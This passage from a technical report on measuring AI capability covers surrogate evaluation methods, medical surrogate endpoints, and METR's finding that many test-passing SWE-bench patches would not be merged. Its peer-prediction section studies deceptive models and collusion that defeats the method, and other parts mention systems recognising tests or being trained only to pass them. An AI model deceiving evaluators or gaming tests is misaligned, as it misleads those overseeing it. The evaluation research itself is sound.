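The evaluator must also assume that the trend continues. A U-shaped trend violates this assumption, because a line through its falling side predicts a further fall just before the scores rise. Even without a reversal, the pace can change. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can do, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubles about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Over two years, the length would grow about 11-fold at the slower pace and almost 300-fold at the faster one.

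Errors in the scores can also create a false trend. Suppose three models have true scores of 50, 60 and 70, but the evaluator overrates harder work and so adds 0, 5 and 10 points to their scores. The observed scores are then 50, 65 and 80. Extending that trend gives 95 for the next model, while extending the true trend gives 80.

Extrapolation is worth using when there is nothing better, especially for systems that don't exist yet. An evaluator can first test it where the hard answers are known, for example by training a model on easy maths problems and testing it on difficult ones, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Success there would make the method more credible within mathematics, though not necessarily for software repairs.

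### Peer review

In peer review, J experts each score an output and the evaluator takes the mean:

Û(y) = (1/J) Σⱼ Û_Hⱼ(y).

Kim and colleagues write that several reviewers ensure a more objective assessment. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Suppose reviewer j gives the score U + b + eⱼ, where b is an error that all the reviewers share and eⱼ is the reviewer's own error. If the individual errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the expected squared error of the panel's mean is

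b² + σ²/J.

With b = 6 points and σ = 15, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 16.2 points for one reviewer, 7.8 for nine and 6.2 for a hundred, and it stays above 6 however many reviewers are added.

Reviewers share errors when they have the same training, read each other's comments, or are misled by the same tidy code. Adding reviewers with the same background reduces only the effect of their individual errors, while adding reviewers with different backgrounds may also reduce the shared error.

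Only differential error distorts the capability gap. If the panel overrates the AI system's repairs by 6 points and the engineers' by 2, the measured gap is 4 points too large, whatever the size of the panel. Hiding who wrote each repair helps against prejudice for or against AI, but not if reviewers like the way the AI system writes.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using occasions on which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Conference papers, law reviews and short-story contests could be used in the same way. Using the same standard for both AI and human work makes it more likely that errors cancel, although a prize or an acceptance gives much less information than a score.

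Peer review suits work that has no single right answer but that experts can still understand. When experts can't understand the work, they may all make the same mistake, and adding reviewers would then make the result look more certain without correcting it.

### Tasks with checkable answers

If a program can check the answer, the evaluator doesn't have to judge it. For agents, the program can inspect what they did. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AppWorld, a test in which agents work across several applications and a program checks the resulting state.

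The doubtful assumption is that success on checkable tasks indicates success on the rest. Suppose half of the firm's work is checkable, and the AI system scores 90 on that half and 40 on the other, while the engineers score 70 and 65. The AI system leads by 20 points on checkable tasks but trails 65 to 67.5 overall.

The checker can be wrong too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes contract-review tests in which a program reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions while loading them. The tests also required a system's extract to overlap with the reviewer's by at least half, so they rejected correct extracts that left out boilerplate.

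Another limit is that AI systems now solve most of the older tests of this kind, and a test can't measure the gap between two parties that both answer almost everything correctly. Epoch AI argues that it is obsolete to test reasoning with text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours. One remedy is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Another is to set tasks without a top score, such as making a numerical program run as fast as possible.

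Solving an unsolved problem is good evidence that an AI system can do something new, but unsolved problems are a poor measure of the capability gap between AI systems and people. Test designers select problems that people have failed to solve, so the human score starts at zero and a single solution puts the AI system ahead. A fair comparison would also include problems that people have solved and AI systems have not.

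The firm should prefer checkable tasks wherever it can define a correct result in advance. It should then estimate how much of its work those tasks cover.

### Model judges

A model judge is an AI model that scores other systems' answers. It is cheap enough that the firm could use it to assess every repair. The firm would have to assume that the judge's verdicts agree with trusted judgement, and agree equally well for the AI system and the engineers.

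*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to prompt a judge model. It can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer using a correct solution as a reference. Comparing pairs may reveal subtle differences, but it doesn't show how large they are, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores avoid both problems but are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the evaluator changes the judge.

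The judges in that study are now old, but its experiments show what to look for:

- **Position.** Given two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.
- **Length.** The experimenters took 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 21 times, GPT-4 twice.
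- **Wrong solutions.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes when it could solve the problem itself. With a correct solution to compare, it did so in 3 of 20.
- **Self-preference.** GPT-4 favoured its own answers by 10% compared with human judges, and Claude-v1 favoured its own by 25%, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to say whether the effect was real.

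These biases affect the capability gap differently. An evaluator can remove the effect of position by asking the judge twice and reversing the order of the answers the second time. A preference for length cancels only if the AI system and the engineers write equally long answers. Self-preference cannot cancel, because the engineers' work is never the judge's own. The firm should therefore not use its AI system, or a closely related model, as the judge.

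Despite these biases, GPT-4's choices matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This supports using a judge to predict what people prefer, but if people prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a judge that agrees with them will choose it too.

More recent work suggests that what a judge can see matters at least as much as which model it is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%. The judges reached 57% to 59% without the source material behind an answer and 78% to 80% with it. In one case, an assistant claimed that its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge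 approved this answer three times and flagged it only after seeing the passage that stated the cost.

Kumar and colleagues also found that grading with a correct solution helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, however, adding a reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from using the article, plausibly because a good summary can differ from the reference.

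A judge that sees only the changed lines of code can't detect when a repair breaks something elsewhere. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence before deciding, for example by running the code or opening other files. Their gains on existing tests of judges are uneven, but many of those tests measure agreement with preferences, where extra evidence may not matter much.

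Even recent models have trouble judging code quality. Wahi found that a judge rewarded clear names and tidy structure and gave too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. Its ratings were off by an average of 0.96 points on a five-point scale, slightly worse than the 0.92 average error when a fault in the test software replaced every rating with a 3. The sample was only 54 code directories. People rated 15 of them, and a model that Wahi's team had tuned to the human ratings rated the other 39.

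Model judges are most useful for large volumes of open-ended work, provided they have the relevant evidence and the firm compares a sample of their verdicts with the maintainer's. The firm can then correct statistically for some of the judges' error.

### Scoring by mutual predictability

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require judging whether an answer is right. It adapts peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers. Several participants answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to give its answer, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns a reward if its answer improved the expert's prediction.

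In symbols, participant s with answer A_s receives

S_s = Σₜ Σⱼ [log Pⱼ(Aₜ | A_s) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ)],

where t runs over the participants and j over the experts. If reading A_s raises the probability of another answer from 0.2 to 0.5, participant s gains log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, participant s loses log 2, or about 0.69.

The idea is that knowledge helps predict ignorance more than ignorance helps predict knowledge. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who hasn't solved it can't work out the solution from a wrong answer. If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, meaning nobody gains by deviating alone. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version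 of this result for when beliefs differ, provided the group is large and varied enough.

Under the theorem, participants earn rewards for reporting their honest beliefs, which can be wrong. If all the participants share a misconception, an answer that repeats it predicts the others' answers very well.

In the experiments, peer prediction worked best when the models being evaluated were much larger than the model evaluating them, which is where model judges are weakest. Model judges were worse than guessing at detecting deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't answer the question itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score. Most of the deceptive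 models had been instructed to deceive, but the pattern also held for a model that had become misleading through training on human approval.

Detecting deception is easier than measuring correctness. In one test, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correct answers was at best 0.19, and it was −0.16 with the largest expert. An ordinary judge of the same size reached 0.24. All these figures are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no result. A competent judge, where available, may well be a better choice than peer prediction.

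How well scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across domains within a subject, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where domains with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy.

The method can also fail when participants deceive together. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception was advantageous once two of them were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, but Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee against collusion.

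The firm is more likely to face an unintentional version of this problem. If it entered several copies of its AI system alongside a few engineers, the copies would probably write similar answers and so predict each other well. The scores also only rank participants and don't measure the gap between them. Peer prediction is most promising for ranking several independently developed systems on technical questions that no available judge can answer.

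### The surrogates compared

Two surrogates that rest on different assumptions, and so fail for different reasons, check each other better than two of the same kind. If test results and the maintainer's judgement both favour the AI system's repairs, that is stronger evidence than agreement between two model judges that both score tidy code highly.

| Surrogate | Main assumption | Typical failure |
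|---|---|---|
| Simplified environment | Behaviour carries over to real use | The environment omits real difficulties, or the system recognises the test |
| Simulated users | They respond as real users would | They know too well what they want |
| Extrapolation | The trend continues beyond the last case anyone can score | The pace or direction changes |
| Peer review | Reviewers' errors are independent, or equal for AI and human work | Reviewers share a bias towards one party |
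| Checkable answers | Checkable tasks represent the rest of the work | The rest of the work needs different skills |
| Model judge | It sees the evidence it needs and errs equally for both parties | It rewards length, polish or its own style |
| Mutual predictability | Honest, informed answers best predict other answers | Participants collude, resemble each other or share a mistake |

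## Testing whether a surrogate tracks golden utility

A surrogate may not track golden utility, so the firm should test its surrogate before relying on the scores. The firm cannot observe golden utility, so it cannot compare the scores with it directly. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for about four decades and have the most developed theory of it.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

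A trial may need many years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint if they use it in place of the outcome that matters to patients and expect it to predict that outcome.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he wanted a surrogate for which a finding of "no treatment effect" would also be a valid finding about the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment a patient received, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Prentice's main criterion is then

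P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

In words, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment as well does not help them predict the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

The criterion usually requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. People often summarise the criterion this way, but the condition is not sufficient. Suppose a drug prolongs life only by lowering blood pressure. A patient whose pressure is low without the drug is probably healthier than one who needed the drug to lower it. Among patients with the same pressure, the untreated ones may therefore live longer, in which case the equation fails.

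The criterion is also hard to apply. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One reason is that the precision of the result can depend on which measures and adjustments researchers choose. *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) used a trial of the Alzheimer's drug solanezumab to estimate how much of its effect on cognitive decline came through amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The drug had shown no benefit, and the estimates were close to zero, but the width of their confidence intervals varied up to 17-fold across reasonable choices.

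Ignoring the criterion can be much worse than estimating it imprecisely. Some patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors associated these beats with sudden death. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a test of whether suppressing the beats would improve survival. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the treatment worked by the surrogate measure. Over an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch reports, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs must have caused harm that counting extra beats did not detect.

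### The surrogate paradox

The firm could make the same mistake with its tests. Suppose it updates its AI system and tries both versions on the same 100 faults, 60 shallow and 40 deep. A repair to a shallow fault is worth 9 if it passes the tests and 8 if it fails, because the failures are mostly trivial. A repair to a deep fault is worth 10 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

| | Before the update | After the update |
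|---|---|---|
| Repairs of shallow faults that pass | 20 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Repairs of deep faults that pass | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Overall pass rate | 56% | 88% |
| Average worth of a repair | 8.6 | 8.2 |

Repairs that pass are worth more on average than repairs that fail, both before the update (9.6 against 7.3) and after it (9.3 against 0). Yet the update raises the pass rate by 32 points while making the repairs worse overall, because it gains passes where passing adds little value and loses them where passing adds a lot.

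A treatment can harm the outcome even though it improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome. Chen and colleagues named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) points out that it can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome have a strong positive correlation.

What would rule it out? *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that are jointly sufficient:

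- Under either treatment, a higher surrogate value goes with a better outcome.
- The treatment shifts the surrogate upwards, or at least never downwards, at every point of its range.
- Among cases with the same surrogate value, the treated ones do at least as well as the untreated ones.

The update meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the value of passing repairs falls from 9.6 to 9.3 and the value of failing repairs falls from 7.3 to 0. The pass rates alone can confirm only the second condition. To check the first and third, the firm needs to know what repairs made after the update are worth.

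*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) avoids that requirement when the surrogate and the outcome are each either good or bad. It uses outcomes under the old treatment only, surrogate values under both treatments, and the size of the surrogate's effect on the outcome. If that effect exceeds a certain threshold, the paradox cannot occur. The paper illustrates this with an artificial example by Chen and colleagues, modelled on heart-rhythm drugs. The drug gives a good surrogate value to 62 more patients in every hundred, and a good surrogate value raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points, yet the drug lowers that chance by 5 points. By the paper's formula, the surrogate's effect would have to exceed about 37 points to exclude such a reversal, so knowing only that the effect is positive is not enough. The basic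 version of the result also requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate, which is doubtful for an update to an AI system.

### Combining several short-term measures

A single surrogate may miss most of what a treatment does, but several together may miss much less. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine short-term measures according to how well they predict the long-term outcome. Their method uses two sets of data. An experiment shows who received the treatment and what happened in the short term, but not the eventual outcome. A separate, usually older set shows the short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. From the older data, the researchers estimate

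μ(s) = E[Y | S = s],

the average outcome of people with short-term results s. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated averages.

The firm might find from old repairs that passing the tests adds 50 points to a repair's lifetime worth, and that lasting a month without anyone having to undo it adds another 30. If a new system passes the tests 10 percentage points more often but has 20 percentage points fewer repairs that last the month, the estimated effect is

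50 × 0.10 − 30 × 0.20 = −1.

The tests alone would have shown an improvement.

The comparison is valid under three assumptions. First, the treatment was assigned at random, or the researchers can adjust for the factors that determined who received it. Second, all the short-term measures jointly satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, the two datasets are comparable, meaning that people with the same short-term results have the same distribution of outcomes in both.

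Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how this can go wrong. If the older data come from informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. A misleading advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an evaluator who counts clicks will overrate it. Also measuring the time people spend on the website reduces this error but may not eliminate it.

They also tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of results from four places. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and hid who had received training in the other three. An index built from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the actual long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests, so that evaluators of the next training programme know which short-term measures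 to collect.

For the capability gap, the "treatment" is having the AI system write the repair instead of an engineer. The assumptions then mean that two repairs with the same short-term record have the same expected worth, whoever wrote them. If so, the index has no differential error. But engineers wrote all of the firm's old repairs, and the AI system's repairs might pass the same tests and last the same month while leaving the code harder to change. The firm therefore has more reason to doubt comparability than any other assumption.

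### Agreement on items, systems and changes

Cancer researchers have found that a surrogate can predict very well which patients will recover without predicting which treatments help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses women who receive drugs before breast cancer surgery, some of whom have no tumour left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these women had a 56% lower rate of later events, such as relapse or death, than the other patients. But the drugs' effects on tumour clearance explained only 3% of the variation between trials in their effects on later events (confidence interval 0% to 25%).

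Time without disease after surgery is a better surrogate for survival in one type of breast cancer. It passed both tests in eight trials with 21,480 patients. Its correlation with survival among patients was 0.90, and treatment effects on the surrogate explained 85% of the variation in treatment effects on survival.

Buyse and colleagues give several explanations for such differences. Women with less aggressive cancers are likely to do better on both measures, so the measures correlate whether or not the drug links them. The drug may also affect survival in ways the surrogate does not capture. And if doctors treat patients more aggressively after surgery because some tumour remained, a drug that clears fewer tumours may lead to the same survival. Something similar happens in a firm whose engineers rework every repair that fails the tests.

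An AI evaluator can adapt these medical tests as follows. The firm draws a random sample of repairs by the AI system, the engineers and any other systems it wants to compare. The maintainer scores each repair without knowing its author or its surrogate score. The firm can use these trusted judgements to make three checks.

| Check | What the firm compares | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
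| Item by item | Surrogate score and trusted score of each repair | Sorting repairs |
| Across systems | Average surrogate score and average trusted score of each system or team | Comparing systems, or AI with humans |
| For changes | Change in each average when somebody updates a system | Deciding whether an update helped |

A surrogate can pass the item check and still rank systems incorrectly. Suppose three systems have average trusted scores of 60, 65 and 70, and individual repairs vary around each average with a standard deviation of 20. The surrogate gives every repair the same score as the maintainer, except that it adds 12 points to repairs from the first system and 6 to those from the second, perhaps because their style raises its scores. The surrogate averages are then 72, 71 and 70, which reverses the ranking of the systems even though the surrogate and trusted scores have a correlation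 of 0.97 across all repairs.

A surrogate that is almost useless for judging one repair can still be accurate enough to compare most systems. If it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 30 points to each repair's score, averaging over 900 repairs reduces the noise to about one point.

A surrogate that ranks systems well may still fail to show whether an update improved a system. More skilled systems both pass more tests and write better repairs, so average pass rate and average repair quality rise together across systems. But an update that only trains a system to satisfy the tests would raise its pass rate without making it more skilled. The firm therefore has to collect trusted judgements of repairs before and after several updates and check whether changes in the pass rate correspond to changes in those judgements.

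This last check needs more data than it seems to, because its sample size is the number of updates, not the number of repairs the maintainer scores. In the same way, the 11,955 breast cancer patients provided only 12 data points, one per trial. With a dozen updates, the firm can probably detect a very good or very bad surrogate, but not much in between. It may do better to estimate how large a gain in the surrogate must be to predict any gain in the trusted score. Weir and Taylor describe a measure of this kind, the surrogate threshold effect. If past gains of less than 8 points in the pass rate were compatible with no improvement in the trusted score, a gain of 5 points is weak evidence of improvement.

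The results also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, an analysis of ten trials found that drugs' effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. A later analysis of 22 trials put the figure at 46%. Buyse and colleagues give this as an example of how new treatments given after progression can weaken a surrogate. New AI systems come out much more often than new cancer drugs, so the firm should repeat its checks with every major release.

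The capability gap compares only two parties, the AI system and the engineers, so the firm can't calculate a useful correlation. It can instead subtract the trusted score from the surrogate score on each sampled repair and average the differences for each party. Subtracting the engineers' average from the AI system's gives the differential error relative to the maintainer's judgement, which the firm could then correct for.

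### When one answer is common

Evaluators often report how frequently a surrogate agrees with trusted judgement, but this percentage can be misleading. If 95% of the firm's repairs are good, a model judge that accepts every repair agrees with the maintainer 95% of the time and never finds a bad one.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive a better measure. Let x be the true share of good repairs, TPR the share of good repairs that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of bad repairs that it also accepts. The share it accepts overall is

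y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x).

If two parties differ by Δx in their true share of good repairs, the judge measures a difference of

Δy = (TPR − FPR) · Δx.

The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two measures rank judges in the same order. The judges that Kumar and colleagues tested without source material had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59%, so they would shrink a true gap of 10 points to less than 2.

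One of the comparisons in Collot and colleagues uses 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% violate a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations it flags | 76% | 57% |
| Acceptable answers it leaves alone | 85% | 92% |
| Raw agreement with the reference labels | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B agrees more often because most answers are acceptable and it raises fewer false alarms, but Judge A preserves more of a real difference between two systems. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, picking the one with the highest balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked systems best 75% of the time, while picking by raw agreement found it 68% of the time.

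The formula for Δy holds only if the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both parties. Suppose 80% of the AI system's repairs are good and so are 80% of the engineers'. The judge accepts 95% of the good ones from either. It also accepts 40% of the AI system's bad repairs, which look tidy, but only 10% of the engineers'. It therefore accepts 84% of the AI system's repairs and 78% of the engineers', a 6-point gap when the true gap is zero, even though its raw agreement with the truth is 91%. The firm should calculate both rates for each party separately.

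That takes a larger sample when bad repairs are rare. If 5% are bad, 400 reviewed repairs contain about 20 bad ones, and an estimated FPR of 30% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reviewing extra repairs that the judge rejected would find more bad ones, but it would distort both rates unless the firm reweighted the results.

### When trusted raters disagree

These calculations treat the maintainer's verdict as correct. If several maintainers disagree and the firm uses the majority verdict as its reference label, that label can depend on how the question lets them answer, as Guerdan and colleagues show.

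A rater picks one option in a forced-choice question, but marks every option that seems reasonable in a response-set question. For example, 30% of maintainers might consider a repair clearly acceptable, 20% might consider it clearly unacceptable, and 50% might think it could reasonably go either way. In a forced-choice question, the last group has to pick. If four in five of them give the repair the benefit of the doubt, 70% of all maintainers accept it. If only one in five does, 40% accept it. The majority label can therefore change from "accept" to "reject" without anyone changing their opinion of the repair.

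This matters for testing a model judge because the judge may resolve doubtful cases differently from people. Suppose the maintainers tend to accept doubtful repairs and the judge tends to reject them. The judge then looks inaccurate on repairs where its answer was reasonable. Another judge may score higher only because it also tends to accept doubtful repairs, even if it makes more mistakes on the clear cases.

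The firm can avoid much of the problem by asking maintainers for response sets, or by adding a "could go either way" option and telling them exactly when to use it. It then has to decide what counts as acceptable. In the example, 80% of maintainers consider acceptance reasonable and 70% consider rejection reasonable, so the decision depends on whether the firm wants to release anything defensible or hold back anything doubtful. Guerdan and colleagues treat choosing this kind of cut-off as a policy decision.

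Having maintainers rate some repairs twice would give a rough idea of how much they disagree through inattention. Guerdan and colleagues assume in their model that all raters are equally prone to such lapses, which is a convenient but unrealistic simplification.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference

Sometimes no rater is trustworthy enough to serve as the reference. Statisticians can then use latent-class methods, which treat the correct answer as a hidden, or latent, category and infer each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree.

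A simple version shows how this is possible. Three raters judge each repair as good or bad. Assume that rater i is right with probability aᵢ on good and bad repairs alike, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If cᵢⱼ is twice their rate of agreement minus one, then

cᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

With three raters there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, so

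(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of repairs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a₁ − 1)² is 0.64 and rater 1's accuracy, a₁, is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether any of the repairs were good, but does have to assume that the raters do better than guessing, because the equations also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

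In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which allows many raters, several possible answers and different error rates for each answer. It starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving accurate raters more weight. It alternates between these two steps until the results stop changing.

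Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect medical tests are enough if they are applied to two groups of patients with different rates of disease. The firm could do the same with its software tests and a model judge, using two groups of repairs with different shares of good ones. In each group, the two verdicts can combine in four ways. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so each group gives three independent figures, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: the share of good repairs in each group (two) and each surrogate's error rates on good and bad repairs (four).

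The method requires each surrogate to have the same error rates in both groups. Using the AI system's repairs as one group and the engineers' as the other would estimate the two shares the firm wants to know, but only by assuming that each surrogate's error rates are the same for both, which is what the firm needs to find out.

Shared mistakes are an even greater threat. Suppose two model judges always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while the maintainer is right 90% of the time, independently of them. The judges agree with each other on 100% of repairs and with the maintainer on 66%. From these rates, the formula estimates an accuracy of 100% for each judge and 66% for the maintainer. Because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, it can rank judges that make the same mistakes above a more accurate maintainer.

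With only three raters, the equations fit perfectly, so the firm gets no warning. More raters would provide more agreement rates than unknowns, and the firm might notice that two raters agree suspiciously often. But if everyone, including the maintainer, mistakes tidy code for good code, the hidden category that best explains their verdicts is "tidy", and no pattern of agreement would reveal the difference. Latent-class methods are therefore most credible when the raters work in very different ways, such as a test suite, a person reading the code and a record of later faults.

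### The regress objection

One might object that testing a surrogate is circular. Showing that it tracks golden utility requires knowing golden utility, in which case the evaluator wouldn't need the surrogate. Otherwise, the evaluator can only compare it with another surrogate, which needs testing in turn.

The objection is weaker when the outcome is only slow or expensive to observe. Cancer researchers eventually learn who survived, and they need the surrogate for the next drug. The firm can likewise follow some old repairs for years and use the results to test a surrogate for new ones. Both must still assume that the relationship between surrogate and outcome holds for the new cases. Athey and colleagues prove that when one dataset lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment, the data cannot contradict their main assumptions. Researchers can test Prentice's criterion only with data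 on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same cases, as they had for the training programme.

When nobody will ever observe the outcome, the objection is much stronger. Write T for the trusted score. The surrogate's error then has two parts:

Û − U = (Û − T) + (T − U).

A sample of trusted judgements measures the first part but not the second. If the surrogate and the maintainer both overrate the AI system's repairs by 6 points, they agree perfectly, so the surrogate passes every check even though the measured gap is 6 points too large.

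Still, the firm can learn something about T − U without knowing U. It can plant faults in otherwise good repairs and count how many the maintainer finds. It can give a specialist a full week with a few repairs that the maintainer judged in an hour, then compare their judgments. It can also check whether repairs with high scores led to fewer fault reports later. These checks are imperfect, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. But the checks are unlikely to share all the maintainer's errors, so a maintainer who does well on all of them deserves more trust than an unchecked one.

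Trusted judgements thus answer the objection fairly well for work that people can assess with enough time, but much less well for work that nobody can assess. For that work, the firm can test the surrogate and the maintainer only on easier repairs, and must assume that both remain accurate on the hard ones. This is the comparability assumption again, and testing more easy repairs cannot check it.

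## What happened when surrogates were checked against real use

Researchers in software, medicine and office work have made the kind of comparison the firm needs, between a surrogate score and evidence closer to golden utility. Such evidence includes a maintainer's decision on a repair, or the conclusion a person reached after consulting a medical chatbot. Most of these surrogates overrated the AI systems, some underrated them, and a few ranked several systems in exactly the right order.

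### Passing the tests is easier than satisfying a maintainer

SWE-bench Verified comes closest to the firm's situation. It consists of 500 problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. The AI system receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. One set failed before the original fix and should now pass, while the other passed before and should still pass.

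METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the test results with the judgments of the projects' maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the project.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they decided whether they would accept it.

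The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still an average of 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

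The 68% figure is based on only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals don't account for. The adjusted difference would be roughly 20 points if the true figure were 61% and roughly 27 if it were 75%, so the tests clearly overrated the models either way.

Some rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem, even though they passed every test.

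These tests are of little use for measuring a capability gap between AI systems and people. Each project's developers wrote the tests to go with the human patches, so human work always scores 100% and no AI system can appear better. Among patches that pass, however, the tests favour the AI systems. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches but only between a third and a half of the AI patches, so scoring both groups at 100% overrates the AI patches by 18 to 35 points relative to the human ones. METR warns against treating this as a fair contest, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review.

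The tests could also overstate how much a model update helped anyone who wanted code ready to merge. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose, because the newly passing patches were often badly written.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5, the estimate was 39 minutes based on the tests and 2 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates were 31 and 6 minutes, so GPT-5 ranked higher on the tests but lower with the maintainers. The tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates, and METR is confident only that the tests give much higher figures overall.

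The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old, and METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the code quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. Still, the result makes it a little less surprising that developers in METR's first productivity trial took longer with AI, at a time when the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

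### Tests that reject correct work

METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests the tests rarely fail valid patches.

OpenAI found many more wrongful rejections by looking where models fail most. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

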